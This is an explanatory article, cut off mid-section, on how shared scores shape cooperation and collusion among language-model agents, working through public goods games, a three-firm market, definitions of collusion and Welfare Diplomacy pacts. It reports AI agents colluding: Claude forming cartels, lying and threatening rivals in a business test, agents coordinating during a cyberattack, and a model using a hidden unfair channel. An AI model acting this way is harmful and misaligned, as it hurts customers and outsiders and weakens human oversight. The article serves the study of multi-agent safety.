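# Shared welfare scores, cooperation and collusion among language-model agents in multi-player games

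## The games, the agents and the kinds of score they are given

A language-model agent is a language model, like those behind chat assistants, that receives the state of a game as text and replies with messages and moves. Researchers put several agents into one game to see how they share, bargain and fight. The games range from two-choice problems found in economics textbooks to full board games in which players negotiate privately. In many of these studies, one line of the agent's instructions specifies whose score it should maximise.

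Suppose four agents each run a country on a map. Each agent could be told to maximise its own country's points, or the total of all four countries. Alternatively, two neighbours could be told to maximise their combined total, with the other two countries as outsiders whose results do not count. The map and the legal moves are the same in all three cases, but the objective may affect whether the agents make a non-aggression pact, whether some of them combine against the rest, and whether a peaceful agent still defends itself when a rival attacks.

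### How an agent plays

Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, built language-model agents for a variant of the board game Diplomacy in which a country earns points by keeping fewer armies than its territory could support. On each turn, a program writes two prompts for the model. The first, the system prompt, gives the rules, the objective and the reply format. The second describes the position: who owns what, where the armies are, how many points each country has, the orders from the last three turns, and the messages the player has exchanged with the others.

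The model replies with private reasoning, a list of orders and a set of messages. After several rounds of messages, the program carries out the final orders and writes the new position into the next prompt. The orders don't have to match the messages, so an agent can promise peace and order an attack in the same reply. The agent's only record of the game is what the program writes into the prompt, so it can learn of an attack from five turns back only through summaries of old messages and the attack's effects on the map.

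Simpler games need shorter prompts. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, had six players pay into a common pool over ten rounds, and each prompt contained the rules, the full list of past payments and a request for the next one. The prompt did not show the running total, so an agent that needed it had to add up the payments. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, asked each agent to give a probability for every available action, and a program then drew the move using those probabilities.

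In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the model describes a strategy in plain language and turns it into computer code, which plays every round in the model's place. The players cannot send messages, and they see only how many others cooperated in earlier rounds, so any pact between them would have to form without direct communication.

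### Four objectives

Everyday phrases such as "do well" or "win" blur four different instructions:

- beat the others, that is, maximise the gap between your result and theirs;
- maximise your own score, whatever the others get;
- maximise the sum for all players;
- maximise the sum for one group of players.

The last two are shared scores. The players whose results a shared score counts are called its members. Psychologists make some of the same distinctions between people. UBC Sauder's questionnaire, the *Ring Measure of Social Values*, distinguishes competitive (own outcome minus the others'), individualistic (own outcome) and cooperative (joint outcome) orientations.

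One formula covers the whole list. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a survey, give a weighted sum of the players' payoffs as a common form of shared objective. If the weights may also be zero or negative, agent *i*'s objective is

$$S_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,u_j$$

where $u_j$ is the result of player *j* and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that agent *i* puts on it. An own score has weight 1 on the agent itself and 0 on everyone else. The sum for all has weight 1 everywhere. A group's sum has 1 for members and 0 for outsiders, and an agent out to beat the others has 1 for itself and negative weights for its rivals. A zero is indifference: an agent with a group score gains nothing from an outsider's loss as such, and loses nothing by causing it. With a negative weight the rival's loss is itself a gain.

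Whether an agent tries to beat the others or to maximise its own score can change the outcome of a game. In the pool game of Huynh and colleagues, six players start with 40 units each, and if the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a known probability. Suppose that probability is 90 per cent and five players have each paid 20. If the sixth also pays 20, the pool reaches its target and all six keep 20. If the sixth pays nothing, it has a one in ten chance of keeping 40, an average of 4, while the other five average 2 each. An agent maximising its own score should therefore pay, since 20 is more than 4, but an agent that cares only about finishing ahead should refuse, since it then leads by 2 on average instead of drawing level. Refusing cuts the group's expected total from 120 to 14.

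Real prompts are often less clear-cut than this. Tewolde and colleagues tell each agent to "maximize your total points", which plainly means the agent's own score. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026), a study of four agents with assigned roles, includes a condition that adds the same instruction to every prompt, to maximise "your numerical payoff". The economist John Horton wrote one prompt for a shared score, "You only care about the total payoff of both players", and one for an own score, "You only care about your own payoff". Phelps and Russell quote his wording in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023).

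Other researchers describe a character and let the model decide how much each player's payoff counts. Phelps and Russell tell one agent that it is a cooperative individual who seeks the best outcome for all parties, then a few lines later tell it that the aim is to earn "as much money as possible", without specifying for whom. Willis and colleagues ask for a strategy with a particular attitude and change only the word that describes it. One set of words is "collective", "prosocial", "benevolent" and "altruistic", and the other is "selfish" and its synonyms. UBC Sauder defines an altruist as someone who maximises other people's outcomes and a cooperator as someone who maximises the joint outcome, so the first set arguably mixes two objectives.

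The standard prompt of Huynh and colleagues gives the player no goal, though it includes the claim that the group "must" reach its target. A variant adds that only the player's own final cash payoff matters. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), a simulation of prehistoric hunter-gatherers, gives one type of agent a morality that extends to everyone, but defines its "ultimate success metric" as the spread of its own family. It is hard to know in advance whether the universal morality or this group score will determine the agent's moves.

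The word "welfare" can refer to different kinds of score. In Mukobi and colleagues' game, Welfare Points are each agent's own score. Each agent is told that it should maximise its own country's points and is "not trying to get the most" points. Without that second instruction, a model could easily treat the game as a contest to score more than the other countries. Their code can also rename the points "Oppression Points" without changing the scoring rule. Willis and colleagues use "social welfare" for the total that all players earn, but the term could just as well be used for the total earned by one team's members.

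The meaning of a high welfare value also depends on whether welfare is the agents' objective or only the researchers' measure. Mukobi and colleagues give each agent its own score and afterwards compute how well all seven countries did together. A high value in their setup means that agents with separate goals reached a good outcome for everyone, while the same value from agents with a shared score would mean only that they had followed their instructions competently.

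### Zero-sum games, general-sum games and equilibrium

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is another side's loss. Two players who divide ten points can move from 5–5 to 7–3, but the total stays at ten. (Strictly, this is a constant-sum game, but subtracting five from each result makes the sum zero.) Standard Diplomacy is zero-sum because there is one prize, and Mukobi and colleagues point out that even temporary cooperation between some players comes at the expense of the others. An instruction to maximise the sum for all players gives an agent no reason to prefer one outcome over another in such a game, since every outcome has the same total. An instruction to maximise one group's sum does give it a reason, but whatever the group gains, the other players lose.

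*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses groups of three players because that is the smallest number at which anything like a coalition can form.

In a general-sum game, the players' total payoff can vary with their choices. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues use, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, for a total of 4. If both defect, each gets 1, for a total of 2. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0, for a total of 3.

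A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, because a player who switches to defection rises from 2 to 3. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would raise both players from 1 to 2. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off, but neither player can make it alone.

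If both players' objective is the sum of their points, both cooperate, because cooperating adds one point to the total whatever the other player does (from 2 to 3, or from 3 to 4). This removes the dilemma without changing the rules. If only one player has the shared score, that player still cooperates, because a total of 3 is better than 2, but an opponent scored only on its own points defects and gets all 3.

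Some games have several equilibria. In the pool game with a 90 per cent risk, one equilibrium is for nobody to pay, because no player can fill the pool alone. Each player then expects to keep 4. In another equilibrium, everyone pays 20 and keeps 20. Agents scored on their own payoffs can settle on the better equilibrium without any conflict of interest, as long as each expects the others to pay 20.

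In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Two or three players may still gain by changing strategy together, so Mukobi and colleagues also test deviations by pairs.

### Welfare as a sum and as a product

Social welfare is any measure of how well all the players do together. Usually it is the sum of their scores. The main alternative here is Nash welfare, the product of the scores, which is low if any one player does badly and zero if any player gets nothing.

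Suppose three players start with 2 points each, for a sum of 6 and a product of 8. Two of them make a deal that leaves them with 4 each and the third with 0. The sum rises to 8, the pair's total doubles from 4 to 8, and the product falls to 0. The deal is not a Pareto improvement, because the third player is worse off. An agent told to maximise either the sum for all players or the pair's total would approve the deal, while one told to maximise Nash welfare, which is the product, would reject it.

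The sum and the product can rank outcomes differently even when no player scores zero in those outcomes. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each may swerve. Suppose both get 3 if both swerve, a driver who swerves alone gets 1 while the other gets 5, and both get 0 if they crash. The sum is 6 whether one driver swerves or both do, but the product is 9 if both swerve and 5 if only one does. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of two-player games, compares the sum, the product and the worst-off player's score. The same outcome is best by all three measures in 90 per cent of its scenarios, and the exceptions are all games of Chicken.

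The product depends on the baseline from which each player's result is measured. The general formula in Mukobi and colleagues subtracts each player's baseline, called the "disagreement point", from that player's result before multiplying. In their experiments, they set this baseline to zero. They also take the seventh root of the product, since there are seven countries, to return the number to the scale of a single player's score.

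### The social dilemma

A social dilemma is a game in which each player does better by holding back, whatever the others do, and all of them do worse when everyone holds back. The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to any number of players. Four players each have one unit, to keep or to put in a common pot. The organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, including those who put nothing in. With *k* contributors a player receives

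$$\pi_i = \frac{2k}{4} + (1 - c_i)$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if that player contributes and 0 if not. This is the payoff rule of Willis and colleagues for a group of four.

| Contributors | Each contributor gets | Each non-contributor gets | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7 | 8.44 |
| 4 | 2 | – | 8 | 16 |

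If all four players contribute, each gets 2. If none does, each gets 1. A lone free-rider keeps its unit and gets 2.5, while the others get 1.5 each. A contributor gives up one unit and gets half a unit back, so contributing lowers its own payoff by 0.5 whatever the others do. It also gives 0.5 to each of the other three players, so the total payoff rises by 1.

An agent scored on its own payoff therefore keeps its unit. An agent trying to beat the others also keeps it, because contributing would leave it half a unit worse off and each rival half a unit better off. An agent told to maximise the sum for all contributes, even if no other agent does. Hao and colleagues describe agents with mixed motives, which put weight α on their own payoff and 1 − α on a collective one. Such an agent contributes when α is below two-thirds if the collective payoff is the sum, or below one-third if it is the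 average. The choice between sum and average makes no difference to an agent that pursues only the collective payoff, but it changes the threshold for an agent with mixed motives.

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) uses the Pareto optimum, an outcome in which no player can do better without another doing worse, as its benchmark for effective cooperation. Universal contribution meets this benchmark, but so does every outcome with exactly one free-rider, because any change would reduce the free-rider's payoff of 2.5.

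Whether players with a group score contribute depends on the size of the group. If two of the four players maximise their joint total, a contribution of one unit by either returns half a unit to each of them, so they are indifferent. With three members, the same contribution returns one and a half units to the group, so all three contribute. Each member then gets 1.5 instead of 1, and the outsider, who has agreed to nothing and contributed nothing, gets 2.5. Any member could raise its own result from 1.5 to 2 by secretly withholding its contribution. Members with a shared score have no incentive to do this, but agents that agree to cooperate while keeping individual scores do.

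## Who is counted in the score, and when coordination becomes collusion

In the public goods game, three members who share a score also help the fourth player. But a shared score can also hurt the people it leaves out. If three agents each run a firm and start counting one another's profits in their scores, they can raise those profits by selling less at a higher price, which hurts their customers.

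A simple shared score adds the agent's own result to a weighted sum of the other members' results:

$$S_i = u_i + w\sum_{j \in M,\; j \neq i} u_j$$

Here $M$ is the set of members and $w$ is between 0 and 1. This is the general formula from the previous section with the same weight $w$ on every other member. It gives a member's own score at $w = 0$ and the sum of all members' scores at $w = 1$. Whoever writes the prompt chooses the weight and the list of members.

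### Three firms in one market

Three firms make the same product. Each decides how much to produce without knowing what the others will do, and the price is then 130 minus total output. Every unit costs 10 to make. If firm *i* produces $q_i$ and all three together produce $Q$, each unit brings in $120 - Q$ more than it cost, so the firm's profit is

$$u_i = q_i\,(120 - Q)$$

Each customer gains the difference between what the product is worth to them and what they pay. The buyer who values it most would have paid almost 130, and the last buyer values it at barely more than the price, so the gains form a triangle with area $Q^2/2$. The total for everyone, profits plus customers' gains, is $120Q - Q^2/2$.

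If firm *i* makes one more unit, it earns the margin $120 - Q$ on that unit, but the price drops by 1 on everything that anyone sells. The firm loses $q_i$ on its own sales. If its score has other members, it also counts their losses at weight $w$. Its best output is therefore the point where

$$120 - Q = q_i + w\sum_{j \in M,\; j \neq i} q_j$$

With own scores, the last term is zero, so each firm's output equals the margin. For three equal firms, $120 - 3q = q$, so each produces 30. Total output is 90, the price is 40, each firm earns 30 × 30 = 900, and customers gain 90²/2 = 4,050. Profits and customer gains total 6,750.

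If firms 1 and 2 share a score with full weight, their combined output must equal the margin, and so must the output of firm 3, which still has its own score. The pair and firm 3 therefore each produce 40. The price rises to 50, the pair earns 40 × 40 = 1,600 together, and firm 3 earns 1,600 alone. Customers gain 3,200, which brings the total for firms and customers to 6,400.

If all three firms share a score, their combined output equals the margin, so $Q = 60$ and the price is 70. Together they earn 3,600, customers gain 1,800, and the total falls to 5,400. If the score also includes customers, the agents maximise $120Q - Q^2/2$. One more unit adds $120 - Q$ to this sum, so they expand until output reaches 120 and the price equals the cost of 10. Profits are then zero and customers gain 7,200.

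| Who shares a score | Output | Price | Firms 1 and 2 together | Firm 3 | Customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90 | 40 | 1,800 | 900 | 4,050 | 6,750 |
| Firms 1 and 2 | 80 | 50 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| All three firms | 60 | 70 | 2,400 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 5,400 |
| All three firms and customers | 120 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 7,200 | 7,200 |

Smaller weights give results in between. If firms 1 and 2 give each other's profit a weight of one half, each produces 24 and earns 864, firm 3 produces 36 and earns 1,296, and the total is 6,552. For any weight $w$, each partner produces $60/(2+w)$ and earns $3600(1+w)/(2+w)^2$, which falls as $w$ rises from 0 to 1, so no positive weight makes the pair better off.

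The weight may also apply in only one direction. Suppose firm 1 counts firm 2's profit in full while firm 2 counts only its own. Firm 1 then produces nothing and earns no profit, even though it follows its objective without a mistake, while firms 2 and 3 each produce 40 and earn 1,600. At full weight, firm 1's objective depends on how much the pair sells, not on which of them sells it, so firm 2, which counts only its own profit, makes all the pair's sales and takes the whole 1,600.

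### Why a wider score can lower the total

If firm 1 makes one extra unit in the market with own scores, the price falls by 1. Firm 1 gains the margin of 30 on the extra unit and loses 30 on the units it was already selling, so it breaks even. Each of the other firms loses 30. Customers pay 1 less on each of 90 units, so they gain 90. Firms and customers together gain 30.

If an agent's score counts only the three firms, the score falls by 60 when it expands output, so it cuts output instead, while an agent whose score counts everyone gains 30 by expanding. Adding rivals to the score includes the people competition hurts but leaves out the people it helps. In the public goods game, a contribution helps both members of the group and outsiders, so widening the group there never makes the total worse.

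Giving customers a small weight in the shared score does not undo the damage. If the three firms maximise their joint profit plus $v$ times customers' gains, they produce $120/(2 - v)$. This reaches 90, the output when each firm maximises only its own profit, when $v$ is two-thirds. With any lower weight, the market does worse than it would with separate scores.

The order in which people join the score also matters. If firm 1 adds customers to its score and leaves its rivals out, it makes 120 units by itself, the price drops to 10, and the total reaches 7,200 immediately. In the table, the total falls before it rises because the rivals join before the customers do.

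All of the 7,200 total goes to customers. Each firm drops from 900 to nothing, which a designer who cares about the firms' survival would be unlikely to want. Nash welfare, the product of everyone's results, is therefore zero. If the product treats all customers as one player, it is highest at an output of 75, where the total is about 6,188, less than when each firm maximises its own score. If the same gains are divided among three equal customers, the best output by this measure rises to 90, and it approaches 120 as the number of customers grows. An agent told to maximise the product therefore needs to know how many players the customers count as.

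### Why the pair loses by sharing

Two firms that look after each other can both end up worse off because the third firm responds. If firm 3 kept its output at 30, the pair would produce 45 and earn 2,025, more than the 1,800 that the two earned separately. But at the resulting price of 55, firm 3 wants to produce more, and the pair's best response is to cut back further. The adjustment stops when the pair has cut 20 units and firm 3 has added 10. Each firm would rather be the outsider, who earns 1,600, than a member of the pair, who earns 800.

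Stephen Salant, Sheldon Switzer and Robert Reynolds published the general result in 1983, for mergers of firms. A merger has the same effect on output as a shared score with full weight. With $n$ separate firms, each earns $(120/(n+1))^2$. If $k$ of them merge, $n - k + 1$ decision-makers remain, and the merged firm earns $(120/(n-k+2))^2$. It beats its members' former earnings only if

$$(n+1)^2 > k\,(n-k+2)^2$$

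which simplifies to $n - k < \sqrt{k} - 1$. The left side is the number of outsiders. With one outsider, the merger needs more than four members to pay; four firms out of five exactly break even. With two outsiders it needs more than nine. A group with less than 80 per cent of the firms always loses. (These figures assume a straight demand line and identical, constant costs, as in the example.)

The pair can avoid the loss for a while by keeping the change secret. The loss comes from firm 3's response, so the pair keeps its 2,025 as long as firm 3 doesn't notice and continues to produce 30.

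### Markets and games where allies do gain

The pair's loss depends on how rivals respond, and in many games they respond differently. Suppose the firms choose prices instead of quantities, and sell products that are similar but not identical. Firm *i* charges a mark-up of $m_i$ over cost and sells $44 - 3m_i + m_j + m_k$ units, so it loses customers when it raises its own price and gains some when the others raise theirs. With own scores, each firm charges a mark-up of 11 and earns 363. If firms 1 and 2 share a score, they each charge a mark-up of 14. Some of their customers move to firm 3, which raises its mark-up to 12. Each partner then earns 392, and firm 3 earns 432.

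Here the outsider's response helps the pair. When firms choose prices for such products, the rival raises its price after the pair does, whereas when firms choose quantities, it produces more after the pair cuts back. The shared score still harms customers, who pay more at all three firms, but it no longer harms its members.

Allies who can seize a rival's assets gain more directly. If firms 1 and 2 can close firm 3 down, they produce 40 each and earn 1,600 each instead of 900, even with separate scores. If they also share a score, they produce 60 in total and earn 1,800 each. Their partnership was unprofitable before because firm 3 expanded, which it can no longer do. Diplomacy is similar because two players who combine their armies can take a third player's territory, and with it the third player's means of fighting back.

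Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, discusses the purest case, the majority game, in *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020). Any group with more than half the players can take a fixed prize and split it as it likes. If A, B and C start with a third each, A and B can take half each and leave C with nothing. C can then offer A two-thirds and keep one-third, which leaves both better off. B, who now has nothing, can offer C two-thirds, and so on. Some majority can improve on any division, so the game has no stable outcome.

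Buterin reads this as a model of why politics never settles. The instability also gives losers some protection, since an outsider can return by offering one of the winners a larger share. A shared score removes that protection. If A and B both maximise their joint total, they already have the whole prize, and C's offer would cut their total from 1 to two-thirds. A therefore refuses, although A alone would have gained, and C stays at zero for as long as A and B share the score.

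### Three tests of collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that collusion has no universal definition. The word usually means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense. Researchers on artificial agents have defined it more precisely in different ways, and the example of the three firms illustrates the differences.

*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) defines collusion by who gains and who loses between two ways of playing the same game, a baseline and an alternative. The alternative is weakly collusive if at least two colluders all do better than in the baseline and at least one victim does worse, whether or not anyone intends it. Strong collusion also requires both ways of playing to be Nash equilibria. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*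 (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) restates the definition but leaves out the equilibrium condition because language models need not play equilibria.

By this test, the three firms collude when they all share a score, because each firm's profit rises from 900 to 1,200 while customers lose 2,250. If only two firms share a score, they are not colluding, because each one's profit falls from 900 to 800, even though customers lose 850. They would be colluding if firm 3 did not react.

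Whether the three firms' arrangement is also strong collusion depends on the game. If they meet once and keep their own profits, the arrangement isn't an equilibrium, because a firm that expects the others to produce 20 each can earn 1,600 by producing 40. If they meet indefinitely and punish any cheating by permanently returning to 30 each, the arrangement is an equilibrium as long as each firm values the next round at least four-sevenths as much as the present one.

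Another test for collusion is whether agents work against the system's purpose. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies teams whose designer has given them a joint objective, and calls a coalition collusive if its choices lower that objective by at least a set amount, even if its members gain nothing. This test suits cases that Hammond and colleagues also worry about, where one AI system checks another and the check works only if the two don't cooperate.

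If the designer of the market wants the highest total for everyone, the pair's shared score is collusive because it lowers that total by 350 compared with own scores. A score shared by all three firms lowers it by 1,350. If the designer instead owns all three firms and wants profit, both arrangements serve the objective, since joint profit rises from 2,700 under own scores to 3,200 when two firms share a score and 3,600 when all three do. Agents that secretly counted their customers' gains would then be colluding by the same test, because they would reduce profit to zero.

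The reference point also needs care. Three firms that have never communicated already fall 450 short of the best possible total of 7,200, so a shortfall alone doesn't show collusion. Nakamura and colleagues instead compare a coalition's results with what the same system produces when nobody colludes, because agents aren't guaranteed to find the optimum.

Mukobi and colleagues ask whether cooperation includes all the players or only some of them. They apply this question to whole games, and say a good test of cooperation should be "differentially globally cooperative", meaning that skilled play rewards cooperation among everyone more than it rewards betrayal or deals at others' expense. If the firms are the only players and the same standard is applied to a single agreement, the pair's shared score would fail because it leaves out firm 3, and the score that covers all three firms would pass.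 Yet the pair's arrangement makes firm 3 richer, and the three-firm arrangement harms customers more than any other in the example. The three-firm arrangement would fail only if customers also counted as players, although their only move is to buy.

| Arrangement | Do members gain while outsiders lose? | Does the total for everyone fall? | Does it leave a firm out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms share a score | No, each member loses 100 | Yes, by 350 | Yes |
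| Three firms share a score | Yes | Yes, by 1,350 | No |
| Three firms count customers too | No, each firm loses 900 | No, it rises by 450 | No |
| Two firms close the third and share a score | Yes | Yes, by 1,350 | Yes |

Only the last arrangement, which involves seizing a rival's assets, fails all three tests. A report that agents "colluded" in a game of conquest therefore applies poorly to a market, and vice versa.

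The test of gains and losses also depends on a baseline, and its formal conditions cannot determine which baseline is legitimate, so someone has to decide that beforehand. The blog post *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* gives an example from computer security. An untrusted AI tries to break into a data centre, a trusted monitor alerts a human, and the monitor and the human shut the AI down. Both of them gain and the AI loses, so by the formal conditions they have colluded against it. The same problem arises in the market. If three firms begin with a shared score and then return to competition, the customers gain and the firms lose, so with two or more customers in the game, competition counts as collusion by the customers.

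Buterin's essay uses "collusion" for undesired coordination in general and emphasizes intentions. He imagines three sellers who would each charge between $5 and $10 independently, and between $8 and $13 if they colluded. A price of $8.75 fits both cases, so an observer can't tell from it whether the sellers colluded. Similarly, the three firms with a shared score charge 70, but three firms with their own scores would charge the same if their unit cost were 50. A judge who doesn't know the costs can't tell the two cases apart from the price.

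Buterin would have a judge look for the agreement, while Foxabbott and colleagues ignore it and compare results with a baseline. Either way, the judge needs information that the moves alone don't reveal. Researchers who experiment with language-model agents can often get both kinds, because they can read the agents' messages and rerun the same game without messages.

Secrecy is evidence that somebody would object to coordination, but it does not define collusion. A reader of the blog post argues that agents who solve a coding task together are cooperating, and that they would be colluding if they hid their message board. The reply in the same discussion gives two counterexamples. Friends who plan a surprise party are not colluding, and many people used the word "collusion" for a group of OpenAI agents that coordinated through an improvised message board during a cyberattack, although an investigation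 found that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to avoid human detection. In the three-firm market, customers lose the same 2,250 even if the firms announce their agreement in a newspaper.

### Can cooperation improve without collusion?

The firms could instead use the same conversation to agree to share a production method that lowers unit cost from 10 to 2. If they then competed as before, each would produce 32 and earn 1,024, customers would gain 4,608, and the total would rise to 7,680, leaving everyone better off. Making this agreement takes the same abilities as agreeing to cut output: the agents have to notice a joint gain, propose terms, believe one another and spot cheating.

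*Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* argues for its title mainly on the grounds that wanted and unwanted coordination have much the same structure, so training that produces one will probably produce the other. Developers already train agents to work together on coding tasks too large for any one of them. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, gives some support from OpenAI's cyberattack incident. OpenAI believes the agents deferred to one another in large part because they had been trained to work under an orchestrating agent. The public evidence is still incomplete, and Anderson treats this explanation as provisional.

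*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) observes that understanding another player helps an agent find a fair bargain, but also helps it find weaknesses to exploit. An agent that can make credible commitments can use them for threats as well as promises. Cooperation also often needs coercion, as when the parties to a contract agree to penalties for breaking it. It would be hard to train away an agent's ability to punish without also weakening the agreements that punishment supports.

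Even so, Dafoe and colleagues propose that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to benefit the world on balance. They argue that cooperation benefits the cooperators directly, while harm to outsiders is a side effect and will plausibly be smaller in total. They add that gains in cooperative skill accumulate, whereas gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both take lessons and remain evenly matched. They also cite history, where larger cooperative units, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have done better than smaller, parasitic ones.

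The three-firm market is a counterexample to the first part when only the firms have the skill, because they gain 900 together while customers lose 2,250. Much of the argument therefore depends on the skill being "widely shared". Suppose customers can organise and bargain too. If talks fail, the firms' shared score leaves them with 3,600 and customers with 1,800. An agreement to produce 120 units raises the total from 5,400 to 7,200, and if the two sides split the extra 1,800 equally, the firms end with 4,500 and customers with 2,700. The total is now the highest possible, as the hypothesis predicts. But customers still have less than the 4,050 they had when nobody could cooperate, because the firms' ability to act together strengthened their position in the talks.

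People who hope to advance cooperation separately from collusion mostly rely on the choice of environment. Mukobi and colleagues' criterion serves this purpose. If skilled play in a game depends mainly on agreements among everyone, then training on that game, or selecting models by their results in it, should favour those agreements over betrayal and narrow deals. An agent trained on the majority game would learn to assemble the smallest winning group, while one trained on the public goods game with a shared score for all would learn to contribute. This argument only concerns what training rewards, so the resulting agent might still be able to collude in another game.

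Dafoe and colleagues suggest that particular skills may also favour cooperation. Cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and don't directly change anyone's payoff, may be one, because a player who finds the messages harmful can ignore them. Contracts that several parties sign may also be safer than commitments that one party makes alone. Both suggestions are plausible for the people who receive the messages or sign the contract. But customers can't protect themselves by ignoring messages that firms send only to each other, and three firms can sign a contract to produce 20 each without their customers' agreement.

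Evidence suggests that training can change agents' dispositions. Anderson recounts that Claude, Anthropic's model, formed illegal cartels, lied and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic traced this to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it left that training out for a later model. Because the cartels grew out of training for competition, adding more rivalry to training is not a safe way to prevent collusion. Zeng and Rudzicz found that the model Qwen2.5-72B's refusal to use a private channel depended largely on how the channel was described. They told agents to maximise their own survival and points in a four-player card game, and offered them a private channel described as unfair to the others. The model always refused it, and always accepted tools that were open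 to every player. When the description left out the unfairness, the model accepted the same channel 58 per cent of the time.

If skill and disposition are both unreliable, the remaining approach is to make narrow agreements hard to keep. *Vitalik Buterin on Nathan Schneider on the limits* quotes Buterin's argument that more coordination can only be good with two people, but can do harm with three, so preventing the harmful kind becomes valuable. His essay lists obstacles that stop harmful deals more often than benign ones: moral reluctance, disputes over dividing the gains, outsiders who organise in response, and the risk that a participant talks. The secret ballot creates a similar obstacle to selling votes, because voters can't prove how they voted. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) collects such mechanisms for use with AI agents,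 including sanctions, audits and leniency for whistleblowers.

Several of these devices depend on members having separate interests, which a shared score removes. Suppose two colluders will each be fined if an inspector catches them, but if one confesses first, that one goes free and only the other is fined. Ignoring any further profits from the deal, an agent with its own score should confess if there is any chance of being caught. An agent that maximises the pair's total score confesses only if that chance is more than one half, because confessing guarantees one fine while staying silent risks two.

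## How a non-aggression pact can hold in Welfare Diplomacy

Agents with separate scores can still keep an agreement if they would lose more than they gain by breaking it. Mukobi and colleagues proved that this is possible in a small version of their game, Welfare Diplomacy, where the players make a non-aggression pact and jointly attack any player who breaks it.

### From Diplomacy to Welfare Diplomacy

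In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each run a European power before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, provinces that each support one army or fleet (a "unit"). Every year has a Spring and a Fall turn. Before each turn the players talk, often in private, and then write secret orders, which they all reveal at once. Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008) lets players promise anything and doesn't make them keep their promises. All units are equally strong and only one fits in a province, so a lone attacker can't dislodge a defender. It needs a second unit that gives up its own move to support the attack. If two equal forces try to enter the same province, neither gets in. A country captures a centre by having a unit there at the end of Fall, and keeps it, even if the unit leaves, until another country's unit ends a Fall turn there. In Winter, countries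 with more centres than units may build new units, but only in vacant centres in their own homeland. The first to control 18 centres wins.

Welfare Diplomacy changes three rules:

- after each Winter, a player receives Welfare Points equal to its supply centres minus its units;
- the game ends after a fixed number of years;
- each player's objective is to maximise its own Welfare Points, and nobody wins.

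Players may also disband units that their centres could support. A country with five centres earns nothing that year if it has five units, but 4 points if it has only one. Players keep the points they have already earned.

Each player in Welfare Diplomacy has its own score, but unlike in standard Diplomacy, one player's gain need not be another's loss. If two neighbours each disband a unit on their common border, both gain a point a year and nobody loses any. Players can still gain from conquest, because a captured centre is worth up to a point a year to its new owner, and the old owner loses the same amount. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) uses a four-year version of the game to test agents that negotiate.

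Mukobi and colleagues also considered a simpler way to stop the game being zero-sum: scoring players on the square root of their final number of centres. Losing a centre would then lower a player's score by more than capturing one would raise it. But they expected players to occupy the neutral centres and then stay still, keeping all their units. Under Welfare Diplomacy's rule, players have to disarm to benefit from peace, which leaves their centres easy to capture.

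### The pact on a toy board

The full map is too complicated for a proof, so Mukobi and colleagues use a smaller board. Each player has one home centre containing one unit. Each home borders a different neutral centre, and all the neutral centres border one another. A unit moving from one home to another must pass through both players' neutral centres.

The pact has a single adjustable number, the year *k* in which everyone disarms. It runs as follows:

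1. In the first year, each player moves its unit into the neutral centre next to its home.
2. Nobody moves again until year *k*.
3. In the Winter of year *k*, all players disband their units and give no further orders.
4. If anyone departs from this plan, the others seize enough of that player's centres to leave it no better off than if it had kept to the plan.

After the first move, each player has two centres and one unit, so it earns 1 point a year. From year *k* onwards it has two centres and no units, and earns 2. In a game of *T* years its total is

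$$1\cdot(k-1) + 2\cdot(T-k+1) = 2T-k+1$$

If everyone disarms in year 4 of a ten-year game, each player gets 3 points from the first three years and 14 from the other seven, for a total of 17. Disarming in year 1 would give each player 20, and waiting until year 10 would give 11. Each player loses one point for every year of delay.

Theorem 1 states that with at least six players, this pact is a Nash equilibrium for every *k* from 1 to *T* except *T* − 2. It adds that disarming a year earlier is always better for everybody. Disarming in year 1 is Pareto-efficient, since every centre then yields its full point every year and there is nothing left to gain. (The theorem leaves out three-year games here, because in those games year 1 is also year *T* − 2.)

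### Why early disarmament needs more help

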